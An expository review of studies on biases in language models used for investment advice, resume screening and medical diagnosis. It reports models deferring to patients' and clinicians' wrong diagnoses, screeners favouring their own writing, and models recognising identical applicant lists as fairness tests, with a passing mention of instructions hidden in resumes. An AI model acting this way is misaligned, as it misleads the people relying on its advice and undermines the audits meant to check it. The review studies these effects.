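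GPT-4o was much better at judging risk. Its 80% ranges contained the actual return 76.9% of the time. In an earlier survey, company executives' 80% ranges for the whole market contained the actual return only 36% of the time. But a range taken directly from the historical data did slightly better than the model, at 79.0%.

GPT-4o could define extrapolation bias and summarise the research on short-term reversals when asked, but it did not apply this knowledge to its forecasts. Telling it that it was a sophisticated hedge fund investor made almost no difference. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt to act as a rational investor who follows the standard economic theory of choice reduced several biases, but only modestly.

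Bini and colleagues also tested forecasting with artificial series, for which the best forecast is known. Each series had a fixed persistence, the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they class as smaller, forecast as though the series were more persistent than they were, as people do. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence. The result suggests that size helps, but it does not describe current models, since those tested date from 2023 and 2024.

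Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, used similar series to test Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model forecast a value, saw one more data point and then revised its forecast. They measured overreaction with the equation

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

where the error is the actual value minus the forecast. A forecaster who makes good use of the data has a b of zero. If b is negative, the actual values tend to fall short after the forecaster has revised upward, which means that the revision went too far. Qwen's b was −0.46 for series with no persistence and −0.26 for fully persistent ones. It therefore overreacted most where the latest value contained no information about the next.

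The same model also forecast next month's returns for real stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its forecast rose by 0.394 percentage points for every extra point of return in the latest month. If it forecast Elena's fund the same way, last month's 4% fall would lower its forecast by 1.6 points, or about $760 on $48,000. That could easily turn advice to buy into advice to wait.

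Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on past returns from 2001 to 2011, paired with the actual returns in the following month, and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The weight on the latest month changed from 0.394 to −0.120, so the same fall would now raise the forecast by half a point. In the artificial series, b moved close to zero. The number of values trained was less than 1% of the number in the model, and the training cost a few hundred dollars. Fine-tuning worked much better than any of the prompts. But the test questions had the same form as the training questions, so it is unclear whether the correction would carry over to a conversation with a client. The negative weight is also appropriate only if reversals continue.

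### Loyalty to a view and to familiar shares

Models behave differently when they read arguments instead of returns. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent reasons to buy and to sell each of 427 large American companies. Each reason predicted a 5% change in the share price. Six other models then read equal numbers of both and had to answer "buy" or "sell", ten times per company, with the arguments in random order. The researchers calculated

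preference score = |buy answers − sell answers| / 10

so a model that answered "buy" eight times and "sell" twice scored 0.6. Random answers would score about 0.25 on average. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, and DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84. GPT-4.1, at 0.34 to 0.48, was not far above chance.

Most models answered more consistently about large companies, probably because their training text contained more about them. Lee and colleagues conclude from their scores that these models prefer large companies, but the scores can't show this, because a model that always said "sell" would score as high as one that always said "buy".

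The researchers next picked the industry and size group in which each model's preferences were strongest and gave it more arguments against its view than for it. When every argument opposed the view, the models reversed it almost every time. Even a few supporting arguments made reversals much rarer, especially for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. This resembles confirmation bias, but an analyst with a well-founded view need not abandon it because a prompt contains three invented arguments against it and two for it. A model should change its mind if its preference is weak but need not if it is strong, and the models roughly followed this pattern. The experiment could not show whether the strong preferences were well founded.

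In another version, one side argued for momentum, the idea that recent winners will keep rising, and the other for the contrarian view that they will fall back. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, four of them by a statistically significant margin. When the arguments against the preferred view predicted a 15% change and those for it only 5%, most models still reversed their decision less than 60% of the time, which is harder to defend than the preference itself.

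The contrarian preference is the opposite of extrapolation. This may be because models repeat "buy low", which is common advice in financial writing, when they read arguments, but continue the pattern when they read a series of numbers. The experiments also used different models, and nobody has given one model the same stock in both forms. Until somebody does, it is unsafe to assume that a model that argues sensibly about momentum also forecasts sensibly.

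Familiar companies dominate recommendations too. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for investments in thousands of invented situations with different budgets, investment periods and risk tolerances. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 if a few products receive nearly everything. The index averaged 0.95 for the amounts invested in stocks, with Apple and Microsoft among the favourites, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it. Zero is the wrong benchmark, because a fund that tracks the whole market also puts far more into Apple than into a small manufacturer. The concern is that a client ends up with a handful of famous shares instead of such a fund.

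### Losses and the purchase price

There is little evidence on how models advise a client who has lost money. A direct test would give a model Elena's case twice, with purchase prices of $40,000 and $60,000, and compare the recommended trades. The closest experiments vary something other than the purchase price.

Chen and colleagues split past returns into gains and losses and compared how people and GPT-4o responded to them in forecasts. People reacted nearly twice as strongly to a loss in the latest week as to a gain. GPT-4o responded more to gains than to losses in the latest two weeks, although it gave older losses lasting weight, as people did. A forecaster who overreacts to bad news is not necessarily loss-averse, but these results do count against a simple claim that models copy investors' sensitivity to losses.

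Bini and colleagues tested something closer to an investment decision by showing models a chart of a stock's price and asking how much of a sum of 1,000 to invest. Visually striking price movements influence people's decisions, and they influenced larger models more than smaller ones. Across the experiments, larger models gave more rational answers about what would happen but more human-like answers about which outcomes to prefer. If the pattern extends to advising clients, larger models will forecast Elena's fund more accurately and still give too much weight to her loss. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, but they did not test this.

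The finance scenarios in FrameBench-HPS describe the chance of future success, not a past gain or loss. A model that becomes cautious when told that a plan has "a 40% chance of not" succeeding might also become cautious when told that a fund is "down 20%", but no experiment described here has tested this.

### Which facts about the client matter

A model can also give poor advice by ignoring relevant facts. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call one form of this "heuristic collapse", in which a decision that should depend on many facts depends almost entirely on one or two. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other characteristics varied independently, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 investment products.

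They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to its predictive power. The table shows the share contributed by the client's stated risk tolerance when the model predicted the amount invested in stocks. In one condition, the language models had to search the web for current interest rates and market conditions first.

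| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Income contributed little predictive power, and age and the investment timeline were secondary except in GPT-5.4, which used the facts more evenly. Web search made portfolios more diversified, but it also led the three GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios. Each characteristic's share of the predictive power depends on how widely it varies among the invented clients. Relying heavily on one fact is sometimes sensible. For GPT-4o, 83.8% of the predictive power for tax-advantaged accounts came from whether the client was saving for education, which is the purpose of one of those accounts.

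Risk tolerance may deserve much of its weight too. In a simple model that Robert Merton published in 1969, an investor without a salary should hold

stock share = expected extra return of stocks / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

With an extra return of 5% and a variance of 0.0324, the share in stocks is 51% for a risk aversion of 3 and 31% for a risk aversion of 5. Age and wealth do not appear in the formula, but they matter once the investor has a salary. A steady income resembles a large holding of bonds, so a young worker can take more risk with savings. Ross and Lo object that financial rules require an adviser to consider the client's capacity for risk as well as willingness to take it. A client who says "aggressive" but needs the money in two years should not hold mostly stocks.

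A model that relies heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance can also pass on the client's recency bias. Ross and Lo note that investors understate their tolerance after recent losses and overstate it when markets are rising. If last month's fall moved Elena from "moderately aggressive" to "moderate", a model could recommend fewer stocks without making its own forecast. A test that changed only the returns in the prompt would miss this effect.

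Estimating a client's risk tolerance from other facts also introduces error. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) had models score 1,720 client profiles on a scale from −14 to 28. By the researchers' formula, the most cautious clients should have scored around −5, but GPT-4o gave them 2.3 on average and GPT-4o mini gave them 7.7. A score of 2.3 is still in the conservative range, but 7.7 would classify a cautious client as moderate. Changing the client's country, an irrelevant feature, moved GPT-4o's score for cautious clients by less than a point, which is much smaller than its general overestimate.

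### Advice over a lifetime

The strongest evidence that models use clients' circumstances sensibly comes from Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked about 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice, and kept 952 sets of prompts. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the program picked a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the advice into dollar amounts, and random draws determined investment returns, pay and job losses.

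A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and their average stock share was about 30%. If they followed GPT-5.2's advice, almost everyone would own stocks, and nearly all the stocks would be in diversified funds. The average stock share would be around 65% and would decline after about age 45. Almost everyone would also have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over a fifth of respondents in every age group had less. These patterns match the life-cycle theory of saving, which holds that people should own diversified stocks, reduce their stock share as they age and keep a reserve for emergencies. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

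GPT-5.2 also recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding 2 points less in stocks when a prompt mentioned inflation or a recession. When a prompt mentioned hardship, it recommended saving about 10 points less. The theory supports both changes, although if a client worries about recession because the market has just fallen, the more cautious advice would include a small recency effect.

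These findings conflict with heuristic collapse less than they first appear to. Every client in Ross and Lo's study had a stated risk tolerance, whereas only about 40% of the respondents' investment questions mentioned risk. Without that information, a model has to rely more on other facts about the client. The two projects also measure different things. Advice can move in the right direction when a client's circumstances change and still depend mostly on risk tolerance.

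GPT-5.2's advice also departed from theory in its details. It favoured round numbers, and 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that leaves many retirees spending less than they could. After a job loss, it recommended cutting spending by about half, even for people with enough savings to avoid such a cut.

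GPT-5.2's handling of existing portfolios matters most for Elena. When returns changed a simulated person's stock share, the model mostly recommended keeping the new share. Its recommendations moved almost one-for-one with the market's effect, about twice the inertia that earlier research found in households. Neither supplying the current portfolio nor using a detailed prompt written by the researchers fixed this, though the prompt did reduce the other departures. The model tended to advise on new savings and seldom told people to rebalance existing ones. Elena would probably stay at 54.5% in stocks. After a boom, the same habit would leave her with more stocks than her plan allows, as chasing recent returns would.

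The user's stated gender also affected the advice, although it was irrelevant. Men's prompts led to more stocks than women's, and about a third of the gap in diversified stocks remained when the prompts were identical except for "I am a man" or the female equivalent.

### Human advisers as the comparison

Human advisers share several of these faults. In a study reported in 2012, Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers tended to support clients who chased recent returns and steered those with cheap, diversified index funds toward funds with higher fees. In 2021 Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers traded frequently and chased returns even with their own money, so sales incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The same three and Stephen Foerster had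 earlier found that a client's choice of adviser explained more about the portfolio's risk than the client's own characteristics, including age and risk tolerance.

By that standard, GPT-5.2's preference for diversified funds is an improvement, and a model that relies on the client's risk tolerance is at least using a fact about the client. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Rumpf and colleagues (2026), who compared models directly with professional advisers. The models responded far more to clients' risk preferences than the advisers did, but their recommendations also varied considerably at random. No comparable test covers extrapolation, because the people in Chen and colleagues' comparison were contest participants, not advisers.

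Older software is a better comparison for some decisions. Gao and colleagues cite research finding that robo-advisers, which manage portfolios by fixed rules, reduced trend chasing and the disposition effect among their customers. Rebalancing Elena's account requires only her target and her current balances. A firm could leave the $4,800 trade to a fixed rule and use a language model to explain it to her.

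## Order, halo and anchoring in the screening of job candidates

An employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it cannot check a screening model's decisions against results. Researchers instead test these models on resumes that they write or edit themselves.

### Six ways to ask for a judgment

An employer can ask a model to assess resumes one at a time or to compare them. When assessing a single resume, the model can pass or fail the candidate, rate them on a short scale such as 1 to 5, score them from 0 to 100, or mark each qualification on a checklist as present, absent or unclear. When comparing resumes, it can pick the stronger of two or rank a list.

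The order of candidates can directly affect only the pair and ranked-list formats. In the other formats, the model reads each resume in a new conversation, without seeing any other candidate. Order can still matter indirectly, for example if two candidates score 85, one interview slot is left, and the software keeps whoever applied first.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared all six formats on the same resumes. For each of 14 jobs from the Indian labour market, including backend engineer and orthopaedic surgeon, they had GPT-5.6 write a resume that met every requirement. They then removed evidence of one to three required qualifications, or added evidence of one to three preferred ones. This gave 15 versions per job and 210 resumes in total. Experts in each field compared edited resumes with the originals and agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgments,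 even though the form highlighted the edits. The intended order is therefore open to some dispute.

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged every resume 20 times. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which each model's average judgment fell after the researchers removed required qualifications.

| Model | Pass or fail, one removed | Score, one removed | Pass or fail, three removed | Score, three removed |
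|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Scores separated the candidates much better than pass-or-fail decisions did. Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself, because an average of 20 scores nearly always changes a little, and a random change would go in the expected direction about half the time. But the scores fell in at least 79% of jobs, and the pass-or-fail format had serious failures of its own. When candidates lost all three qualifications, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted them less often in only two of the 14 jobs. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for the backend engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted that candidate every time.

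The checklist looks like the safest format because a person can verify each entry. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 noticed only 26% of removed ones and DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed 87%.

Employers that screen by score also need a cut-off, and the appropriate one differs between models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass-or-fail decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two models. A score of 60 would pass with the first two models but fail with the others, so an employer that changes models without changing its cut-off may interview different people.

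### Which place in the list helps

Roy and colleagues showed the models each pair of resumes in both orders and let them choose the stronger one or declare a tie. All four models chose the stronger resume significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker resume was more likely to win in those cases, although some of the remaining answers may have been ties. They also tested lists of four resumes in all 24 possible orders. The strongest resume was the most likely winner overall, but its chances were highest in last place and fell the closer it was to the top.

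This resembles the recency effect in GPT-4o's ratings of guilt, but other experiments with resumes found that models favor candidates listed earlier. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two resumes for each of 700 job descriptions. They chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. The preference was significant in 21 of the models, while the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, preferred the second candidate.

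Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank lists of four applicants of differing quality for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. Being first in the list raised an applicant by 0.11 rank positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender, signalled through names, was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the result supports only the claim that order mattered about as much as the demographic effects auditors look for. Both effects are small. Order may have had less effect than in the pairs of Roy and colleagues because the applicants differed widely in quality.

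In longer lists, models can be worse at picking out a suitable candidate who appears in the middle. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, used real recruitment data and gave models lists of 15 candidates, one of whom matched the job. ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, did well when the match came first and much worse as the match moved down the list, with a slight recovery in last place. GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model, did better when the match was at either end than in the middle.

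An apparent order effect can come partly from labels. Du and Liu labelled candidates with the letters A to O, so the first candidate was always "A". One version of a model, which they had fine-tuned on lists of resumes, seemed to favour the first candidate. That preference disappeared when they shuffled the letters, so the model had mostly been favouring the letter "A". They then changed how the model processes each resume and its place in the list, which reduced the difference between the best and worst positions from 0.208 to 0.014 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. An employer that uses a commercial model cannot make such changes.

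Roy and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran found different directions for the order effect even though both used lists of four and models current in 2026, so list length and the age of the models do not explain the difference. The two studies also used different models, resumes and instructions, and nobody has varied these one at a time. An employer therefore has to measure the direction for its own model, prompt, labels and list length by running the same resumes in different orders, and repeat the test whenever it changes any of those four things.

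### A thousand pairs in one order

Suppose a recruitment agency has 1,000 vacancies, each with two equally good finalists, and its software always lists the two alphabetically by surname. If the model has the average preference that Rozado measured, the jobs divide as follows:

first-listed candidates = 1,000 × 0.635 = 635

second-listed candidates = 1,000 × 0.365 = 365

Without an order effect, each group would get about 500 jobs. Alphabetical order shifts 135 jobs from the second-listed candidates to the first-listed, so the second group loses 27% of its expected 500 jobs. Someone called Zhang would be listed second nearly every time. If the model favoured the second candidate, as the models of Roy and colleagues did, someone called Adams would be at a disadvantage instead.

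The finalists are equally good, so the agency's clients lose nothing and the problem won't show in the quality of the hires. A recruiter who reviews the choices has no reason to overturn any single one, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that people often follow a biased screener's recommendations anyway.

Listing each pair in random order would stop the same people from losing every time. This is fair to equal candidates, but a stronger candidate could still lose to a weaker one through an unlucky draw. Asking about every pair in both orders is better, because the software can treat a choice that changes with the order as a tie and send it to a person. Rozado's average implies that at least 2 × 0.635 − 1 = 27% of such pairs would get a different winner if the order were reversed.

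Testing every order of candidates becomes impractical for longer lists. Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, and 15 in more than a trillion. Scoring each resume separately avoids the problem but loses some accuracy. In Du and Liu's recruitment data, a large commercial model ranked the matching candidate slightly higher when it read all 15 resumes together than when it judged them one by one (0.78 against 0.75 on their measure).

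Du and Liu also tried to use the bias to improve accuracy. A separate program sorted the resumes to put likely matches first, the position most models favour. The small model's accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and the large one's from 0.78 to 0.79. But the sorting further disadvantages candidates whom the program underrates, because it also gives them a worse place in the list. The same order would lower accuracy with a model that favours last place.

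### Names and forced choices

Roy and colleagues also tested whether models responded to names by adding Indian surnames to the resumes. Some surnames were from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects from discrimination, and the rest were from other groups. They found no significant average difference in scores or shortlisting.

Individual scores sometimes diverged sharply, though. For a software job with two required qualifications missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The cut-off that matched the model's own decisions was 73, so only Duraisamy would have got through. Nadar is the protected surname in this pair, but Nemotron-3-Ultra gave 78 to a lawyer with a protected surname and 55 to one without. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show how large a gap can get, not how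 often one occurs.

There was no average difference for those surnames. With first names typical of five ethnic groups in the United States, however, Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models showed none. Vohra and Ravikiran found no difference by race or gender that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But in a 2025 experiment reported in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, five leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men among candidates with identical qualifications.

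The format of the question may explain some of these conflicts. Rozado had models choose between two resumes and swapped the names between them. The models chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. Adding "she/her" or "he/him" after a name also raised a candidate's share of choices, to 53%. When the models scored the same resumes one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored higher by a negligible amount (0.09 standard deviations), and no single model showed a significant difference. When a model has to choose between two nearly equal candidates, a preference too weak to change a score can decide the choice. The same reasoning applies to the order in which candidates are presented.

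Allowing ties removes the pressure to rank equivalent applications differently. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four different names and let them assign equal ranks, the models tied all four every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race.

Such ties don't prove that a model is fair. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models these requests and asked about their purpose, the models described the lists of identical applications as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for lists in which the applicants' quality also varied. Real applicants are never identical, so the varied lists are a better guide to how a model will treat them.

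### Summaries that pull the score

In some hiring systems, a model summarises each resume, and a recruiter or a second model then reads only the summary. A favourable or unfavourable phrase in the summary can act as an anchor.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented resumes. The models summarized each resume under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that evaluated the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The evaluative sentence was usually stable too, but it occasionally changed a lot. For one applicant to a chief executive post, it described the ability to direct staff under one name, and managing staff and being accountable for the finances under another.

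GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on the original resume, the evaluative sentence alone or the full four-sentence summary. The table shows how often an applicant's ratings differed by two points or more across the eight names. The last column covers the tenth of cases in which the evaluative sentence varied most.

| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini, all cases | Gemma, all cases | Most variable tenth |
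|---|---|---|---|
| Original resume | 5.4% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Evaluative sentence alone | 14.0% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% | 15.2% |

Across all cases, ratings based on the full summary were about as stable as ratings based on the resume. In the most variable tenth of cases, large differences were twice as common with the full summary, even though its three factual sentences were meant to correct the evaluative one. Compared with the resume, the evaluative sentence alone raised the rate of large differences by 26.7 points and the full summary raised it by 8.0, so about 30% of the extra instability remained when the factual sentences were included.

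Nghiem and colleagues call this anchoring, and the description fits, but some of the evaluation's influence on the score is reasonable. A four-sentence summary leaves out most of the resume, so a reader has to rely on the evaluation more than someone with the whole document would. The rating models never read the full resume and the evaluation together, as a recruiter with both on the screen would. A stricter test would attach a favourable or an unfavourable evaluation to the same full resume and measure how much the score changed.

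The changes had no consistent direction either. Some groups scored higher than others on average when the models rated original resumes, but these differences became negligible when the models read only the evaluative sentence. An audit that compared group averages would then have found nothing wrong, even though an individual could still gain or lose two points. This variation is mostly random, not a bias for or against any group. Of the cases in which a new name greatly changed the tone of the evaluative sentence, 72 to 88% also changed greatly when the researchers ran the same name twice. An employer can therefore find most of these cases without knowing anyone's race or gender, by generating each summary twice and having a person review those that differ.

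### Prestigious schools and employers

In hiring, a halo effect could come from a famous school or employer. Hayate Iso and colleagues reported in 2025 that models matching resumes to jobs had become less biased by gender and race, but that educational background still influenced them significantly. That influence isn't necessarily a halo effect, because selective universities and employers choose among many applicants, and having been at one is some evidence of ability.

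The checklist format allows a cleaner test of the halo effect. An experimenter could remove all evidence of automated testing from the backend engineer's resume, then make two versions that differ only in whether the previous employer is unknown or famous. The famous employer might justify a slightly higher overall score. But if the model marked automated testing as "absent" for the unknown firm and "present" for the famous one, it would be substituting the employer's reputation for missing evidence.

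Something similar may explain why MiniMax-M3 missed so many removals. The rest of each resume was still strong, and the model may have inferred the missing skill from it. Roy and colleagues did not test this explanation. Such an inference can be reasonable, since most experienced backend engineers know how to query a database, but a checklist fails its purpose if it records assumptions as evidence.

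### Resumes that a model wrote

Models also tend to favour resumes written by a model. This differs from a halo effect because only the wording changes, not the facts about the candidate. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots became common and had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write their own versions. Each model then judged its own version against others. After controlling for the quality of the content, major models' measured preference for their own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%.

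The term "self-preference" fits some models better than others. A model that favoured its own writing should also prefer it to another model's. DeepSeek-V3 did, especially against Llama 3.3-70B. GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for its own writing over human writing, but it did not consistently prefer its own versions to other models', so it may be favouring a style that chatbots share.

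Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their resumes with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written resumes. If 10 in 100 candidates with human-written resumes made the shortlist, 12.3 to 16 in 100 of those who used the model would. The number of places is usually fixed, so these gains reduce other applicants' chances. The disadvantage for candidates with human-written resumes was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

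Some advantage for polished writing is legitimate, and human employers give it too. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which help from writing software improved resumes and increased hiring. But when the content is equally good, the extra preference rewards applicants for their choice of software, which has nothing to do with selling or accounting. Unlike hiding instructions to the screener in a resume, benefiting from this preference requires no intent to deceive, since an applicant may only have wanted help with spelling.

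Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce language models' preference for model-written over human-written resumes. One instructed the evaluator to ignore where a resume came from and consider only its substance. The other combined the evaluator's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These methods reduced the preference by 17 to 63%, depending on the model.

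## When a user's belief enters the advice, and when two biases add or cancel

People who consult a model usually already have an opinion, and they often include it in the question. If the opinion is wrong, the advice may correct it, repeat it or make it worse, depending on whether the model's own error is in the same direction as the user's and how far the model defers to the user.

### The arithmetic of two errors

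A caterer has to estimate how many guests will come to a wedding. The true number is 100 and she expects 110, so her error, h, is 10. A model that reads the replies without knowing her guess estimates 106, so its error, m, is 6. If she gives the advice a weight w between 0 and 1, her final estimate has the error

joint error = (1 − w)h + wm

With a weight of 0.5, she settles on 108, an error of 8. That weight is realistic, since *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people making forecasts gave a personal AI's recommendation a weight of 0.55, the same as a human expert's.

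The joint error always lies between the two errors, so averaging alone cannot leave her further out than the worse of the two. If the model had underestimated by 6 (m = −6), the errors would have partly cancelled and left her only 2 guests out. A model that overestimated by 4 would be more accurate on its own but would leave her 7 guests out.

Now suppose she describes the wedding to the model herself. She mentions the cousins who have promised to come and passes over the people who haven't replied. The model's estimate then picks up a share of her error, s, on top of its own:

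joint error = (1 − w)h + w(m + sh)

| Model's own error (m) | Deference (s) | Error of the advice (m + sh) | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 12 | 11 |
| −6 | 0 | −6 | 2 |
| −6 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 |

When the model overestimates and also defers to her belief, she ends up at 111, further from the true value than if she had not asked for advice. When it underestimates and defers, its advice is exactly right, but her joint error is 5, up from 2 when it underestimates without deferring, because correct advice offsets less of her mistake than advice that is wrong in the opposite direction.

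The errors compound, meaning that the joint error exceeds her own, whenever the advice is further out than she is. For a positive h, that condition is m + sh > h, or

m > (1 − s)h

In this case the threshold is 4. Her weight w does not appear in the condition, so trusting the model more increases the damage but doesn't determine whether there is any.

The two errors compound only if the model adds its error to hers. If she simply stated her figure and the model moved its estimate 60% of the way toward it, the advice would be 108.4 and she would settle on 109.2. That advice would be less useful than the model's independent estimate of 106, but it could not move her above 110.

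The calculation also covers only one round. If she took each new estimate back to the model and the weights stayed the same, her error would grow from 10 to 11 to 11.8 and approach m / (1 − s), which is 15. With the model that underestimates, her error would fall from 10 to 5 to 1, pass zero and approach −15. After eight rounds it would be larger in size than the original 10. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports similar growth in an experiment where biased advice increased people's own base-rate neglect.

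In practice the weights aren't fixed either, because people and models discount a figure that looks absurd. Many decisions also aren't numerical. A doctor can't take the midpoint between pneumonia and a blood clot, so switching from a right diagnosis to a wrong one loses the right one entirely.

### Patients and doctors with the wrong diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues measured how a patient's mistaken belief affects a model's diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in 1,273 licensing exam cases. The patient described the case evenly in the ordinary version, but in the other it insisted on a wrong diagnosis drawn from the exam's answer options, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. Six models each talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers. In a further test, o1-mini, a reasoning model, read the conversation and chose the answer instead.

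| Model that talked to the patient | Own answer, ordinary patient | Own answer, insistent patient | o1-mini's answer, ordinary patient | o1-mini's answer, insistent patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
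| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 25% accuracy is what guessing would give, but it wasn't guessing, because 81% of its errors matched the patient's diagnosis. It therefore gave the patient's answer in about 61% of consultations. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46.7% of errors matched the patient's diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with one third, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. That benchmark is too low because they had the patient believe the most plausible wrong option, which a model would choose more often than the others anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of deference in the stronger models.

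Instructions to the models helped little. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, while telling them to look out for the patient's bias changed it by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Passing the conversation to o1-mini worked much better for the weaker models, and Zuo and colleagues report that it recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy in most cases. Much of that gain comes from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since it also raised scores with the ordinary patient. But a second model that reads a slanted conversation does not give an independent opinion. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, the patient's insistence lowered the pair's accuracy by 12.4 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4o alone and 2.1 when o1-mini conducted the interview itself.

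These patients never changed their minds and were always wrong, but real patients are sometimes right, and a model that gave their views no weight would lose information. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both right and wrong opinions from doctors. The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, some run at several levels of reasoning.

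Lopez and colleagues had each configuration list possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, and then again with a clinician's list added. They instructed it to make its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. The added list was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misleading one, which left out that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They ran each version 20 times.

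The expert's list raised the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4. With the misleading list, GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 lost 10.4 without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

On these averages, showing a model the clinician's list improves the model's own list as long as clinicians include the right diagnosis more than 5.4 / (20.4 + 5.4) = 21% of the time. Passing that threshold doesn't mean the doctor benefits, however. A doctor who already has the right diagnosis on her list gains little from reading it again, although the expert's list also helped models rank the correct diagnosis first. She needs the model most when her list lacks the right diagnosis, and in those cases showing the list to the model made its advice worse.

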